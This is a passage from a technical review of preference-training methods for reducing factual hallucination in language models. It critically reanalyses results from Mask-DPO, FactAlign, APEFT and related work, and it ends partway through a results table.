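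Still, 2.1 points is a small difference on 177 questions, and the paper gives no margin of error. In FActScore's counts, the difference is about 0.2 more supported claims and 0.4 fewer unsupported ones per answer. Masking may also have changed the model more than plain DPO did. The masked sum has fewer terms, so the probability of each remaining sentence has to change more to lower the loss by the same amount. The researchers did not test whether plain DPO would do as well with different settings.

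The two checkers also differ on how much the model improved. According to ANAH-v2, the number of correct sentences rose by 19 per cent after Mask-DPO training, but FActScore showed almost no change in the number of supported claims per answer (5.95 before and 5.90 after). One explanation is that many of the additional sentences contain little information. In the paper's one example, the untrained model correctly explained that a hei-tiki is carved from greenstone. After training, the model left that out, mentioned Māori cultural heritage three times and ended by saying it hoped the answer had helped.

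The source of the labels mattered at least as much as the mask under ANAH-v2. FactTune and plain DPO both credit whole answers, and Gu and colleagues name the labels as the main difference between them. FactTune's labels came from FActScore. Changing the labels gained 11.6 points under ANAH-v2, compared with 9.1 for the mask. Under FActScore, changing the labels gained only 0.8 points, compared with 2.1 for the mask.

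Finer credit can also hurt performance if it is based on the wrong signal. SePO, a method that uses another model's estimates to choose which tokens to train on, scored 58.45, ten points below plain DPO. The researchers suspect the model making the estimates was unsuited to the task.

In another trial, they kept the mask but gave the model a reference document when it wrote the winners. The score fell to 39.43, well below the untrained model's, which matches what Lin and colleagues found with whole-answer credit. Here the winners' false sentences received no credit, so rewarding them cannot have caused the drop. Crediting true sentences seems to help only when the model could have written them without help.

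### Biographies as an unfamiliar subject

For the out-of-domain test, Gu and colleagues asked for 183 biographies and scored them with FActScore alone, since ANAH-v2 had no training on biographies.

| Model | FActScore | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 30.29 | 16.83 | 31.57 |
| FactTune | 37.97 | 15.93 | 23.97 |
| Mask-DPO | 39.39 | 12.16 | 15.24 |
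| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | 40.47 | 23.58 | 31.59 |

Mask-DPO gained 9.1 points and came close to a model almost nine times its size. But its biographies contained 28 per cent fewer supported claims than before, as well as about half as many unsupported ones. It removed 3.5 unsupported claims for each supported claim it lost, while FactTune removed 8.4. (Pooling the counts gives precisions of 34.8, 39.9 and 44.4 per cent for the first three rows, higher than the reported scores, perhaps because pooling gives more weight to longer answers.)

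Whether Mask-DPO beat FactTune therefore depends on how much one values completeness. At $K = 26$, which Song and colleagues used for biographies, the reported scores and average counts give a rough F1@K of 0.43 for Mask-DPO, 0.47 for FactTune and 0.41 for the untrained model.

The answers may be shorter because ranking by precision tends to favour brevity. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues note that DPO exploits this by producing much shorter answers. The mask changes which sentences get credit, but not the rule for choosing winners.

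The researchers compared masked and plain DPO with ANAH-v2's labels only in-domain, so the biography test can't show whether the mask helped. FactTune differs from Mask-DPO in both its labels and how it assigns credit, and either could explain a difference in their biography scores. If anything, the test favoured FactTune, whose labels came from the same checker that scored the biographies.

Retained gain doesn't settle the comparison either. When FActScore is used for both tests, Mask-DPO gained 6.1 points in-domain and 9.1 out of domain, a ratio of 1.48, while FactTune's ratio was 2.37. With ANAH-v2 as the in-domain measure, the ratios fall to 0.32 for Mask-DPO and 1.01 for FactTune. A ratio above 1 probably means that FActScore is more sensitive to improvements in biographies, the task it was built for, than in answers about miscellaneous topics. FactTune has the higher ratio with either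 measure, partly because it gained less in-domain.

### More topics and nearer topics

Gu and colleagues also varied the training questions while keeping the method the same. That experiment is more informative about transfer than the comparison with FactTune, although ANAH-v2 did all the scoring and the test questions were the in-domain ones.

| Topics | Questions per topic | Total questions | Score |
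|---|---|---|---|
| 894 | 3 | 2,682 | 65.04 |
| 2,682 | 1 | 2,682 | 69.03 |
| 1,788 | 3 | 5,364 | 71.56 |
| 2,682 | 2 | 5,364 | 73.03 |
| 2,682 | 3 | 8,046 | 77.53 |

For the same number of questions, spreading them over more topics improved results by 4.0 points in the smaller set and 1.5 in the larger. A developer with a fixed labelling budget should probably add topics before adding questions about the same ones. More questions per topic also helped, and nothing in the table suggests that adding either had stopped helping.

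To study the effect of distance between training and test topics, the researchers represented each topic as a vector taken from a language model's last hidden layer. They matched each training topic to the closest test topic, then divided the training topics matched to each test topic into a nearer and a farther half. Llama scored 73.43 when trained on all the nearer halves and 68.94 when trained on all the farther ones. InternLM2-7B scored 67.42 and 64.99, respectively.

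These differences of 4.5 and 2.4 points appeared only when the vectors came from the model being trained. With vectors from other models, the differences were 0.2 to 1.3 points, about the same as the differences between two random halves (0.5 to 0.8). Grouping by whole questions instead of topics gave Llama a difference of only 0.2 points.

Llama scored 49.19 without training. The farther topics raised its score by 19.8 points and the nearer ones by 24.2, so the farther half still produced 81 per cent of the nearer half's gain. "Farther" is relative here, however, because both halves came from one dataset with the same kind of question, and the experiment did not vary format or length.

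### Does training rearrange the model's knowledge?

Gu and colleagues explain transfer with a hypothesis about how a model stores facts. They picture a graph whose nodes are topics. Two topics are close if the model tends to confuse them, for example by attributing one composer's works to another. Training on one topic separates it from its neighbours, which should also make the model more accurate about those neighbours. Each model would have its own graph, depending on its pre-training.

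The results on distance fit this hypothesis, and a simpler explanation would not predict the dependence on the model's own vectors. But the hypothesis explains only the advantage of near topics. Most of the gain also appeared with far ones, which suggests a more general cause, such as a tendency to leave out doubtful claims. The fall in claims per biography also suggests this.

The researchers also sampled up to 256 answers per question and kept the one that ANAH-v2 rated highest. They cite earlier work in mathematics in which models scored about the same before and after training once there were enough samples to choose from, a sign that training had only made existing good answers more common. Here the trained model stayed ahead of the untrained one, which they take as evidence that its knowledge had changed.

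The results are less clear than that. The gap between the untrained and trained models narrowed from 22.9 points with one sample (47.8 against 70.7) to 13.1 with 256 (81.0 against 94.1), although the trained model's remaining error was then less than a third of the untrained model's. With 16 samples, the untrained model reached 73.4, more than the trained model reached with one, so it could evidently already write answers that accurate by ANAH-v2's standard. A trained model that had simply become more cautious would also stay ahead at every sample size, because the same checker picked and scored the answers.

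The other evidence comes from 200 training pairs. After training, the average distance between a topic and the names mentioned in the preferred answers had fallen by 1.97, and the average distance to the names in the rejected answers had risen by 4.09. Some change of this kind is unsurprising, because training had raised the probability of the preferred answers and lowered that of the rejected ones. A better test would measure distances for topics left out of training and check whether they changed most where accuracy improved most.

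### Good and bad sentences without pairs

DPO needs two answers to the same question, which is awkward for single sentences because a sentence in one biography often has no counterpart in another. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, removed this requirement with Kahneman–Tversky optimization, which needs only single answers marked good or bad. Its name comes from two psychologists who proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. The loss is

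$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big],\qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y)-z_0]\big)&\text{if } y \text{ is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[z_0-h(y)]\big)&\text{if } y \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad answers count, respectively, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two applies to a given answer. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the model in training and the starting model. The method estimates this divergence from answers paired with the wrong questions.

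With $\beta$ at 0.1 and both weights at 1, the loss starts at 0.5, since $h(y)$ and $z_0$ are both 0. If training raises a good answer's log-ratio to 5 while $z_0$ rises to 1, the loss falls to 0.40. If $z_0$ also rises to 5, the loss stays at 0.5. The loss on a good answer therefore falls only if its log-ratio rises more than $z_0$, which measures the model's general drift.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, though they mostly judged general quality, not factual accuracy. KTO also worked when good and bad examples were unevenly balanced. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still outperformed one trained with DPO after the researchers discarded 90 per cent of the good examples and gave the rest more weight. Handling this imbalance is useful for factual writing, where an answer may have nineteen true sentences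 and one false one. *MR-Align* (2025), a later method for improving the accuracy of reasoning models, also builds on KTO.

KTO may also tolerate wrong labels better. An example loses influence as its log-ratio moves far from the reference point in either direction, so examples whose log-ratio is far on the wrong side for their label have little effect on training. The checker will have mislabeled some of these, but others will be correctly labeled and hard to learn.

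### The sentence-level loss in *FactAlign*

*FactAlign* applies KTO at two levels. An answer is good if its F1@100 exceeds 0.75, and a sentence is good only if the evidence supports every claim in it. The sentence-level loss, fKTO, treats each sentence as a short answer to a prompt made up of the question and the preceding text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fKTO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\lambda_f-v([x,s_{<i}],\,s_i)\big)\Big],\qquad \mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}+2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fKTO}}$$

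Unlike Mask-DPO, this uses every sentence. It lowers the probability of a false sentence in a good answer and raises the probability of a true sentence in a bad one. The whole-answer loss has the opposite effect on those sentences, and we can work out which effect is stronger from the published settings.

At the start of training, with equal weights for good and bad examples, the two losses push the probability of a false sentence in a good answer in opposite directions. The whole-answer loss uses a $\beta$ of 0.1, so it pushes up with a strength of $0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.025$, where 0.25 is the slope of $\sigma$ at zero. The sentence-level loss uses a $\beta$ of 0.5, counts double and is divided by the number of sentences, $N$, so it pushes down with a strength of $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.25/N = 0.25/N$. The two cancel in an answer of ten sentences. In an answer of thirty, the downward push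 is only a third of the upward one, so the false sentence still becomes more likely, though less so than without fKTO. Answers in this study averaged 67 to 135 claims, so most probably had more than ten sentences.

The researchers trained Gemma-2B on a mixture of general preference data and factual questions from 38 broad topics, then removed one component at a time. Each trained model below had one round of training.

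| Training | F1@100 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 61.74 | 77.41 |
| Both losses, all data | 77.10 | 78.44 |
| Without fKTO | 73.12 | 73.27 |
| Without factuality data | 68.86 | 69.93 |
| Without general preference data | 61.33 | 65.72 |

Removing fKTO lowered F1@100 by 4.0 points and precision by 5.2. As with Mask-DPO, the questions, answers and claim verdicts stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the sentence-level loss helped in-domain. It is weaker evidence that the finer credit itself caused the improvement, because adding fKTO also gives factual questions more influence relative to the general data. It puts more weight on precision too, since the answer labels depend on F1@100 and the sentence labels on precision alone. A whole-answer reward that gave precision more weight might have achieved some of the same improvement.

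Other choices mattered about as much. Moving the threshold for a good answer from 0.75 to 0.65 lowered the score by 2.8 points, and moving it to 0.85 lowered the score by 3.4. Two more rounds of training on newly sampled answers added 9.4 points. Without the general data, the model often repeated itself, and F1@100 also fell when Amatya and colleagues retrained the method without that data.

The recall formula printed in *FactAlign* counts all claims, but the reported scores suggest that the researchers counted only supported ones. The starting model averaged 66.8 claims at 77.41 per cent precision. Its F1@100 would be about 72 if all claims counted towards recall and 62 if only supported ones did, and the reported score is 61.74.

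Even so, with $K$ at 100 the measure strongly favours long answers. Over three rounds, Gemma's answers grew from 66.8 to 135.1 claims, while precision rose by only 2.2 points. Its biographies grew from 27.4 to 51.7 claims, and their precision rose from 57.0 to 59.8 per cent. On average, each biography gained about 15 supported claims and 9 unsupported ones. Mask-DPO, by contrast, cut the length of biographies almost in half. Both methods assign credit to individual sentences, so the difference in length probably comes more from how they judge whole answers.

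### Seen and unseen topics

To test transfer, the researchers split the 38 topics in half, trained on factual questions from 19 of them and tested on both halves. These topics are much broader than those in Mask-DPO's data, so even the test on "seen" topics used new questions. The retained gains follow from the reported F1@100 scores:

| Training | Seen topics | Unseen topics | Gain on seen | Gain on unseen | Retained gain |
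|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 61.97 | 61.36 | – | – | – |
| General preference data only | 69.45 | 68.23 | 7.48 | 6.87 | 0.92 |
| With factuality data on the seen topics | 76.49 | 72.23 | 14.52 | 10.87 | 0.75 |

Factuality training kept about 75 per cent of its gain on unseen topics, while training on general preference data alone kept 92 per cent. But the factuality-trained model scored higher by 7.0 points on seen topics and 4.0 on unseen ones, so a developer choosing between the two would want that model despite its lower retained gain.

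Both halves were equally new to the model trained on general data, so one would expect a ratio near 1, and the 92 per cent doesn't really measure transfer. A more useful measure is how much the factuality data added to the general data. (The factuality-trained model almost certainly used both, given how badly the method did without general data.) The factuality data added 7.0 points where the topics matched and 4.0 where they didn't, so 57 per cent of that gain carried over.

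Small errors could change these ratios considerably. When Amatya and colleagues evaluated one model twice on 64 questions from a version of the same test, the two F1@100 scores differed by 1.5 points. If each gain in the table were off by that much in either direction, the retained gain could range from 0.58 to 0.95 for factuality training and from 0.60 to 1.40 for general data.

The split also doesn't isolate the effect of sentence-level credit. The two trained models differ in their data as well as their losses, and the researchers did not train a third model on factuality data without fKTO. Such a model might have retained a larger or smaller share of its gain.

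The split also doesn't show how much of the transferred gain was accuracy, because its only reported metric is F1@100. In the earlier comparison, general preference data raised F1@100 by 7.1 points while precision fell by 7.5 points. The model had learned to write more, which could easily carry over to any topic.

Biographies were scored only on precision. After all three rounds, Llama-3-8B gained 6.6 points on factual questions from the training topics and 7.9 on biographies, a retained gain of 1.20. Phi-3-mini gained 3.9 and 2.9, a retained gain of 0.74. In the later comparison with ACPO, Phi-3-mini had the higher retained gain. The two studies used different checkers and settings, and the gains were only a few points, so neither pair of ratios is strong evidence of how well sentence-level credit transfers.

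## Adding single-fact questions to whole-answer preferences

Mask-DPO and FactAlign change which sentences of a long answer get credit. Yuan and colleagues instead add short questions, each about one fact, to the training data. Their method, APEFT (Atomic Preference Enhanced Factuality Tuning), first appeared in 2024 and was published in 2025. APEFT addresses distribution shift more directly than the work described so far, because the long answers used in training are all biographies and three of the four tests use other kinds of question.

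### Training on biographies alone

Before adding the short questions, Yuan and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct write biographies of famous people. They scored each biography for factual precision and paired higher-scoring ones with lower-scoring ones. They call these pairs "general preferences", but the preferred biography is the more accurate one, as in FactTune.

They trained each model with five algorithms, all offline and all crediting whole answers. Three of them, DPO, IPO and RSO, differ only in what they do with $\Delta = h(y_w)-h(y_l)$, the gap between the log-ratios of winner and loser. DPO always gains a little by widening the gap. The losses for the other two are

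$$\mathcal L_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{RSO}}=\max(0,\,1-\gamma\Delta)$$

IPO trains toward a fixed gap, set by $\tau$, and penalizes going past it. In RSO, a pair stops contributing to the loss once the gap reaches $1/\gamma$. The fourth algorithm, CPO, drops the comparison with the starting model and adds a term for imitating the winner. The fifth is a simplified KTO that works on pairs. Since all five use the same pairs, agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate experiments.

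The tests were new biographies, the open-ended FAVA instructions, false-premise questions and a set of short questions called KUQA. The first two columns below show factual precision and the other two show accuracy, all in per cent.

| Model and training | Biographies | FAVA | False premise | Short questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, before training | 82.11 | 60.37 | 22.99 | 68.09 |
| DPO | 87.35 | 62.37 | 36.18 | 65.11 |
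| IPO | 85.66 | 64.30 | 37.03 | 64.67 |
| KTO | 82.88 | 61.25 | 43.99 | 60.92 |
| CPO | 89.15 | 62.31 | 34.49 | 67.44 |
| RSO | 87.63 | 62.18 | 35.76 | 65.08 |
| Llama-3, before training | 86.37 | 69.14 | 82.91 | 74.29 |
| DPO | 91.94 | 72.32 | 56.01 | 70.21 |
| IPO | 82.81 | 68.11 | 85.76 | 56.15 |
| KTO | 86.17 | 69.24 | 65.93 | 73.95 |
| CPO | 91.25 | 71.43 | 59.92 | 67.21 |
| RSO | 89.82 | 70.93 | 47.26 | 70.84 |

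Yuan and colleagues summarize the out-of-domain results as small increases or decreases. That describes FAVA, where nine of the ten models improved but none by more than 4 points, and the short questions, where all ten got worse. But the changes were larger on the false-premise questions, where Llama-2 gained 11 to 21 points, while Llama-3 lost 17 to 36 points under four of the five algorithms.

The retained gain for Llama-3 trained with DPO is 0.57 on FAVA, −0.73 on short questions and −4.8 on false-premise questions, so no single value could summarize it.

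### Too little change or too much

A model can fail on unfamiliar questions because training hardly changed how it answers them, which Yuan and colleagues call under-alignment. It can also fail because training changed its answers too much, in ways that suit only the training questions, which they call over-alignment. An under-aligned model needs a stronger or clearer training signal, while an over-aligned one needs more varied data or a limit on how much training changes its answers.

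To tell the two apart, Yuan and colleagues adapted a measurement from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). After the trained model writes an answer, they check how highly the starting model, given the same preceding text, ranks each token that the trained model chose. Suppose the trained model writes that Curie died in "1934", and the starting model ranks "1934" second, behind "1944". Training has then moved that token from second place to first. *The Unlocking Spell* calls a token unshifted if the starting model ranks it first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower. Yuan and colleagues count tokens as shifted more readily.

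They applied the measurement to Llama-2's biographies and FAVA answers and concluded that the main problem was under-alignment. Their explanation is that a pair of biographies contains too many facts for the model to identify which one was wrong, so it learns little that it can use elsewhere.

However, the number of shifted tokens is an uncertain guide to how much a model's accuracy has changed. *The Unlocking Spell* compared a Llama-2 chat model with its pre-trained version and found that 7.8 per cent of tokens were shifted. Most of these were stylistic, while tokens carrying knowledge mostly stayed the same. A model could therefore shift many tokens without correcting any facts, while a single shifted token could be enough to correct a date.

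Work on mathematical reasoning shows that a few tokens can have a large effect. *The Imitation Game* (2026) found that imitation training shifted 5.5 per cent of positions and GRPO only 0.2 per cent. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team had a pre-trained model solve competition problems, but substituted a reinforcement-trained model's tokens where the two models disagreed most. Replacing about 4 per cent of the tokens raised accuracy from 8 to over 25 per cent, roughly the reinforcement-trained model's score. Replacing about 5 per cent of the reinforcement-trained model's tokens with the pre-trained model's removed the whole gain.

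Even at the positions where the trained and starting models disagreed most, over 90 per cent of the trained model's top choices were among the starting model's top three, and about 30 per cent were the starting model's first choice. A measurement based on rank would therefore miss many of the changes from training. Factual writing may behave differently, but small counts on FAVA alone don't show that training had little effect there.

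Under-alignment would explain Llama-2's small gains on FAVA, but not Llama-3's fall from 82.91 to 56.01 on false-premise questions after DPO, because an under-aligned model should have stayed near its starting score. By Yuan and colleagues' distinction, the fall looks more like over-alignment. Training on biographies may have taught Llama-3 to go straight to the requested facts, which works poorly when the question contains an error. The token measurements covered only Llama-2's long answers, so they can't confirm or rule this out.

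The size of the fall needs careful interpretation, because the score may depend on whether a model habitually states the correct fact. In *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024) built the test using only facts that a model could state when asked directly. They put a false version of each fact into a question, as in the earlier example of Einstein's Nobel Prize. An answer counted as correct if it contained the true year, so a model that rejected the false year without giving the true one would fail.

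Scores on this test vary greatly with wording. Llama-2-7B scored 79 per cent when asked why a film came out in the wrong year, but 24 per cent when asked about the main characters of "the [wrong year] film". The APEFT paper doesn't state its scoring rule. If it used the same one, Llama-3 could have lost 27 points by no longer correcting dates in passing, which would still be a substantial change in behaviour.

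Another experiment by Yuan and colleagues suggests that the problem is not simply too little training. When they gave Llama-2 more biography pairs, precision on biographies and FAVA soon levelled off, and accuracy on short questions fell sharply. Pairs with a wider difference in precision did not reliably help either. Among equal-sized sets of pairs, those with a moderate difference gave the best out-of-domain results. The researchers suggest that precision measures agreement with outside sources, which may have little to do with what the model knows. Pairs with large differences may also differ more in length and style, which would give the model more spurious features to learn.

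### Turning half-known facts into pairs

To make the signal clearer, Yuan and colleagues build "atomic preferences" from existing biographies. ChatGPT extracts single claims from the preferred and rejected biographies. The model being trained then judges each claim true or false several times, with enough randomness to vary its replies. If $r$ is the share of correct replies, the claim is unknown when $r=0$, known when $r=1$ and potentially known when $r$ is in between.

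Training uses only potentially known claims. Suppose the model correctly calls the claim that Curie died in 1944 false in six of ten replies. Then $r$ is 0.6, and a reply of "false" becomes the winner and a reply of "true" the loser. If the model always judges a claim correctly, or never does, its replies all agree and cannot form such a pair.

The researchers made 2,063 of these pairs for each model and mixed them with the biography pairs. Training still credits each biography as a whole, so a wrong date in the preferred biography still becomes more likely. The atomic pair counters the error only indirectly, by teaching the model to reject the date when asked about it, and it doesn't include the right date.

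### The results test by test

The next table shows how many points each score changed when atomic pairs joined the biography pairs.

| Model and algorithm | Biographies | FAVA | False premise | Short questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, DPO | +0.73 | +1.29 | +2.85 | +4.45 |
| Llama-2, IPO | +2.51 | +1.54 | −6.54 | +7.91 |
| Llama-2, KTO | +1.74 | +2.73 | −3.59 | −0.40 |
| Llama-2, CPO | +0.39 | +3.60 | −3.90 | +3.37 |
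| Llama-2, RSO | +1.43 | +2.93 | +3.37 | +2.49 |
| Llama-3, DPO | −1.25 | −2.83 | +11.29 | +7.06 |
| Llama-3, IPO | +1.94 | −2.84 | +10.23 | +16.38 |
| Llama-3, KTO | −1.31 | −4.51 | +30.87 | +3.40 |
| Llama-3, CPO | −1.03 | −1.85 | +32.49 | +8.21 |
| Llama-3, RSO | −1.71 | −1.53 | +23.94 | +9.39 |

Adding single-fact questions had nearly opposite effects on the two models. Llama-2 improved on both kinds of long answer under every algorithm, but its false-premise score fell under three of the five. Llama-3 got worse on FAVA under every algorithm and on biographies under four, but improved on both short-answer tests under all five.

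Retained gain on FAVA, measured from each model before training, shows the same split. With DPO, adding atomic pairs raised it from 0.38 to 0.55 for Llama-2 and lowered it from 0.57 to 0.08 for Llama-3. CPO and RSO show the same pattern. (Llama-3's biography scores fell under IPO and KTO, so the ratio means little there.)

The claim counts suggest that Llama-2's improvement on FAVA was real. Its answers contained fewer unsupported claims under all five algorithms and more supported claims under four. Llama-3's answers contained an average of 2.5 fewer supported claims and only 0.8 fewer unsupported ones.

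Llama-3's decline is harder to interpret. Under KTO, its average precision on FAVA fell from 69.2 to 64.7 per cent, but the supported share of claims pooled across all its answers rose slightly, from 69.2 to 70.3 per cent. CPO and RSO show smaller discrepancies of the same kind. The average gives every answer equal weight, so a few answers with little supported content could produce this pattern. Perhaps Llama-3 answered some open-ended questions too briefly after training on so many short verdicts.

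The table also shows signs of copying errors. Llama-3's FAVA score and both claim counts for RSO with atomic pairs are identical to those for CPO with another set of questions. The two models also have identical biography results in one IPO condition. If the RSO entry is the wrong one, the evidence that atomic pairs lowered Llama-3's FAVA score comes from four algorithms instead of five.

The 2024 abstract reports an average improvement of 3.45 per cent without naming the baseline. Adding atomic pairs to biography pairs improved results by 4.1 points, averaged over both models, all algorithms and all four tests. The gain over the models before any training is 3.4 points, so the reported figure probably uses that baseline. The abstract in the published record is missing the number and reads "by an average of on both".

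Both averages are poor measures of the effect on long answers. Across the two models, atomic pairs changed precision by +0.3 points on biographies and −0.1 on FAVA, compared with +10.1 on false-premise questions and +6.2 on short ones. Llama-3's improvement on false-premise questions accounts for two thirds of the 4.1-point average gain.

### Judging claims or answering questions

The true-or-false format could explain much of this, because a model that practises judging claims might get better at noticing a false one inside a question. Yuan and colleagues ran a control that bears on the idea, although they designed it to test how they chose the facts. They replaced the atomic pairs with questions from TriviaQA, a general trivia set, about the famous people in the training data. The model had to know each fact only partly, as before, but it now answered the question instead of judging a claim.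 These are the changes relative to biography pairs alone, averaged over the five algorithms:

| Model | Added pairs | Biographies | FAVA | False premise | Short questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Atomic | +1.4 | +2.4 | −1.6 | +3.6 |
| Llama-2 | Trivia | +0.5 | +0.9 | −14.5 | +7.1 |
| Llama-3 | Atomic | −0.7 | −2.7 | +21.8 | +8.9 |
| Llama-3 | Trivia | +0.3 | −1.7 | −8.1 | +12.5 |

In all ten comparisons, the trivia pairs raised accuracy on short questions and lowered it on false-premise questions. Training a model to answer directly thus hurt accuracy when the model should have objected to the question. The trivia pairs also lowered Llama-3's FAVA score under every algorithm, so that loss may come from mixing in short replies of any kind.

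Format alone can't explain the results. Atomic pairs improved short-question accuracy in nine of ten comparisons, even though those questions don't ask for a true-or-false verdict. They also didn't consistently help Llama-2 with false premises, and they helped it more than trivia did on long answers. The atomic and trivia sets differ in both facts and format, so the control can't show how much each contributed. Rewriting the atomic claims as ordinary questions would isolate the effect of format.

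Some of the short-answer gain also comes from reversing damage done by the biography pairs. Under DPO, the biography pairs had lowered Llama-3's false-premise score from 82.91 to 56.01 per cent, and adding atomic pairs raised it to only 67.30. Under KTO, the score with atomic pairs reached 96.80 per cent, but the test contains only false premises, so it can't show whether the model has also begun to object to true ones.

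*Self-Memory Alignment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later trained models on single-fact questions alone, using 24,000 Chinese encyclopedia questions on many subjects. The model answered each question eight times, a verifier compared the replies with a standard answer, and DPO trained the model to prefer its correct replies to its wrong ones. Qwen2-7B and Baichuan1 both improved on all seven tests, which included multiple-choice questions, questions designed to mislead and general instructions.

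Zhang and colleagues also retrained FactTune and FLAME, which rank long answers by accuracy, for comparison. On the study's own short questions, Qwen2's accuracy rose from 56.3 to 58.8 per cent with single-fact training, barely changed with FactTune (56.2) and fell to 55.2 with FLAME. Baichuan1 improved by 9.1 points with single-fact training and by 2 to 3 points with the other two methods. This comparison favours the single-fact method, because the questions resembled only that method's training data. Its gains on the other tests are better evidence of transfer. They also show that training on direct answers does not always make a model worse at handling misleading questions, although it did in the trivia control.

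Training on single-fact pairs can still teach a model spurious features. Baichuan1's accuracy fell from 48.2 to 5.4 per cent when the preferred answers were standard answers from the dataset and the rejected ones were its own wrong replies. Its accuracy was 49.1 per cent when both came from the dataset. Lin and colleagues and Gu and colleagues had seen similar damage in long answers when only the preferred answers drew on a reference text. APEFT avoids this problem because the model writes both replies in each atomic pair.

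The published version, *Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization* (2025), also reports gains in another language. But the seven tests did not measure factual precision in long answers, where atomic pairs had helped Llama-2 and hurt Llama-3.

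## Online training with partial or all-or-nothing rewards

Most of the experiments so far train a model on a fixed set of answers. Online training scores answers as the current model writes them, so the reward must be quick to compute. It also gives the model many thousands of chances to find answers that score well for bad reasons. Developers must also decide how much reward to give a partly correct answer, which matters less when answers are only ranked against each other.

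### From scores to updates

Most recent online work on factual accuracy uses GRPO. In symbols, the advantage of answer $i$ in a group of $n$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

Training then maximizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\text{KL}$$

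Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of that answer's $t$-th token under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the version that generated the answer. Clipping limits each update. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, raising the probability of a token in an above-average answer does not increase the objective further once that probability has risen by 20 per cent. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

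Suppose a model writes four biographies of ten claims each, with 10, 9, 8 and 5 true claims. A fractional reward equals the share of claims that are true, while an all-or-nothing reward is given only to a biography whose claims are all true.

| True claims | Fractional reward | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.07 | 1 | 1.73 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0 | −0.58 |
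| 8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −1.60 | 0 | −0.58 |

Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so the fractional reward makes the false claim in the nine-claim answer more likely and the five true claims in the worst answer less likely. The all-or-nothing reward makes no false claim more likely, but it makes 22 true claims less likely and gives an answer with one error the same reward as an answer with five.

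Flawless answers also become rare as answers get longer. In the earlier example of 20 independent claims, each with a 90 per cent chance of being true, only 12 per cent of answers were flawless. If each claim has a 70 per cent chance, under 0.1 per cent are flawless. A group of eight answers would contain at least one flawless answer 65 per cent of the time at 90 per cent per claim, and 0.6 per cent of the time at 70 per cent. If a group has no flawless answer, every answer in it gets an advantage of zero. Real errors cluster in answers about unfamiliar subjects, so flawless answers are probably more common overall than in this example, but mostly on subjects where the model is already accurate.

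The two rewards also create different incentives for adding claims. Under a fractional reward, an extra claim raises the expected score if it is more likely to be true than the answer's other claims are on average. Under an all-or-nothing reward, an extra claim multiplies the chance of success by its own probability of being true, so adding any uncertain claim lowers the expected score. Only the drift penalty or a separate reward for detail then keeps the answers from getting shorter.

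### Placing credit inside the answer

Online training can also reward parts of an answer separately. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) did this with T5-large, a small model that answered questions from supplied passages. Annotators marked irrelevant text, unsupported facts and missing information. Three reward models trained on these marks scored the relevance of each part of a sentence, the factual accuracy of each sentence and the completeness of the whole answer.

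Training used PPO, which has an extra network that predicts the reward still to come at each token. If the reward for a sentence is higher than the network predicted, the tokens in that sentence receive a positive advantage. Earlier tokens also receive some of that credit, usually less the further back they are.

According to the factual reward model, 74.9 per cent of sentences were free of factual errors before this training, compared with 78.1 per cent after training on whole-answer human preferences and 81.6 per cent after training with the finer rewards. Human checkers also found fewer factual errors with the finer rewards. But annotators had answered different questions for the two kinds of reward, so the rewards differed in what they were based on as well as in how they assigned credit within an answer. The test questions were similar to the training questions. The passages contained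 the facts, so the result concerns careful reading more than recall.

A companion experiment on toxic language better isolates the effect of where rewards are placed. One model received a toxicity score for its whole text, while another received the change in that score after each sentence. The changes add up to the whole-text score apart from a constant, so both models were trained to maximize the same total. Toxicity, measured on the most toxic of four samples, fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single score and to 0.081 with the sentence scores.

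*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) introduced RLFH, which rewards single statements of fact. The model being trained splits its own answer into statements, checks them against Wikipedia and rates how informative each one is. Each statement's reward depends on its truth and importance, and is applied at the statement's last token during PPO training. Each sentence also earns a reward for informativeness, which discourages very brief answers.

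The researchers trained two models on 10,000 multi-fact questions from HotpotQA and tested them on other HotpotQA questions, SQuADv2 questions and biographies. To compare units of credit, they also trained versions that summed the feedback over each sentence or over the whole answer. The first three columns of scores show factual precision in per cent.

| Model | Unit of credit | HotpotQA | SQuADv2 | Biographies | Biographies answered |
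|---|---|---|---|---|---|
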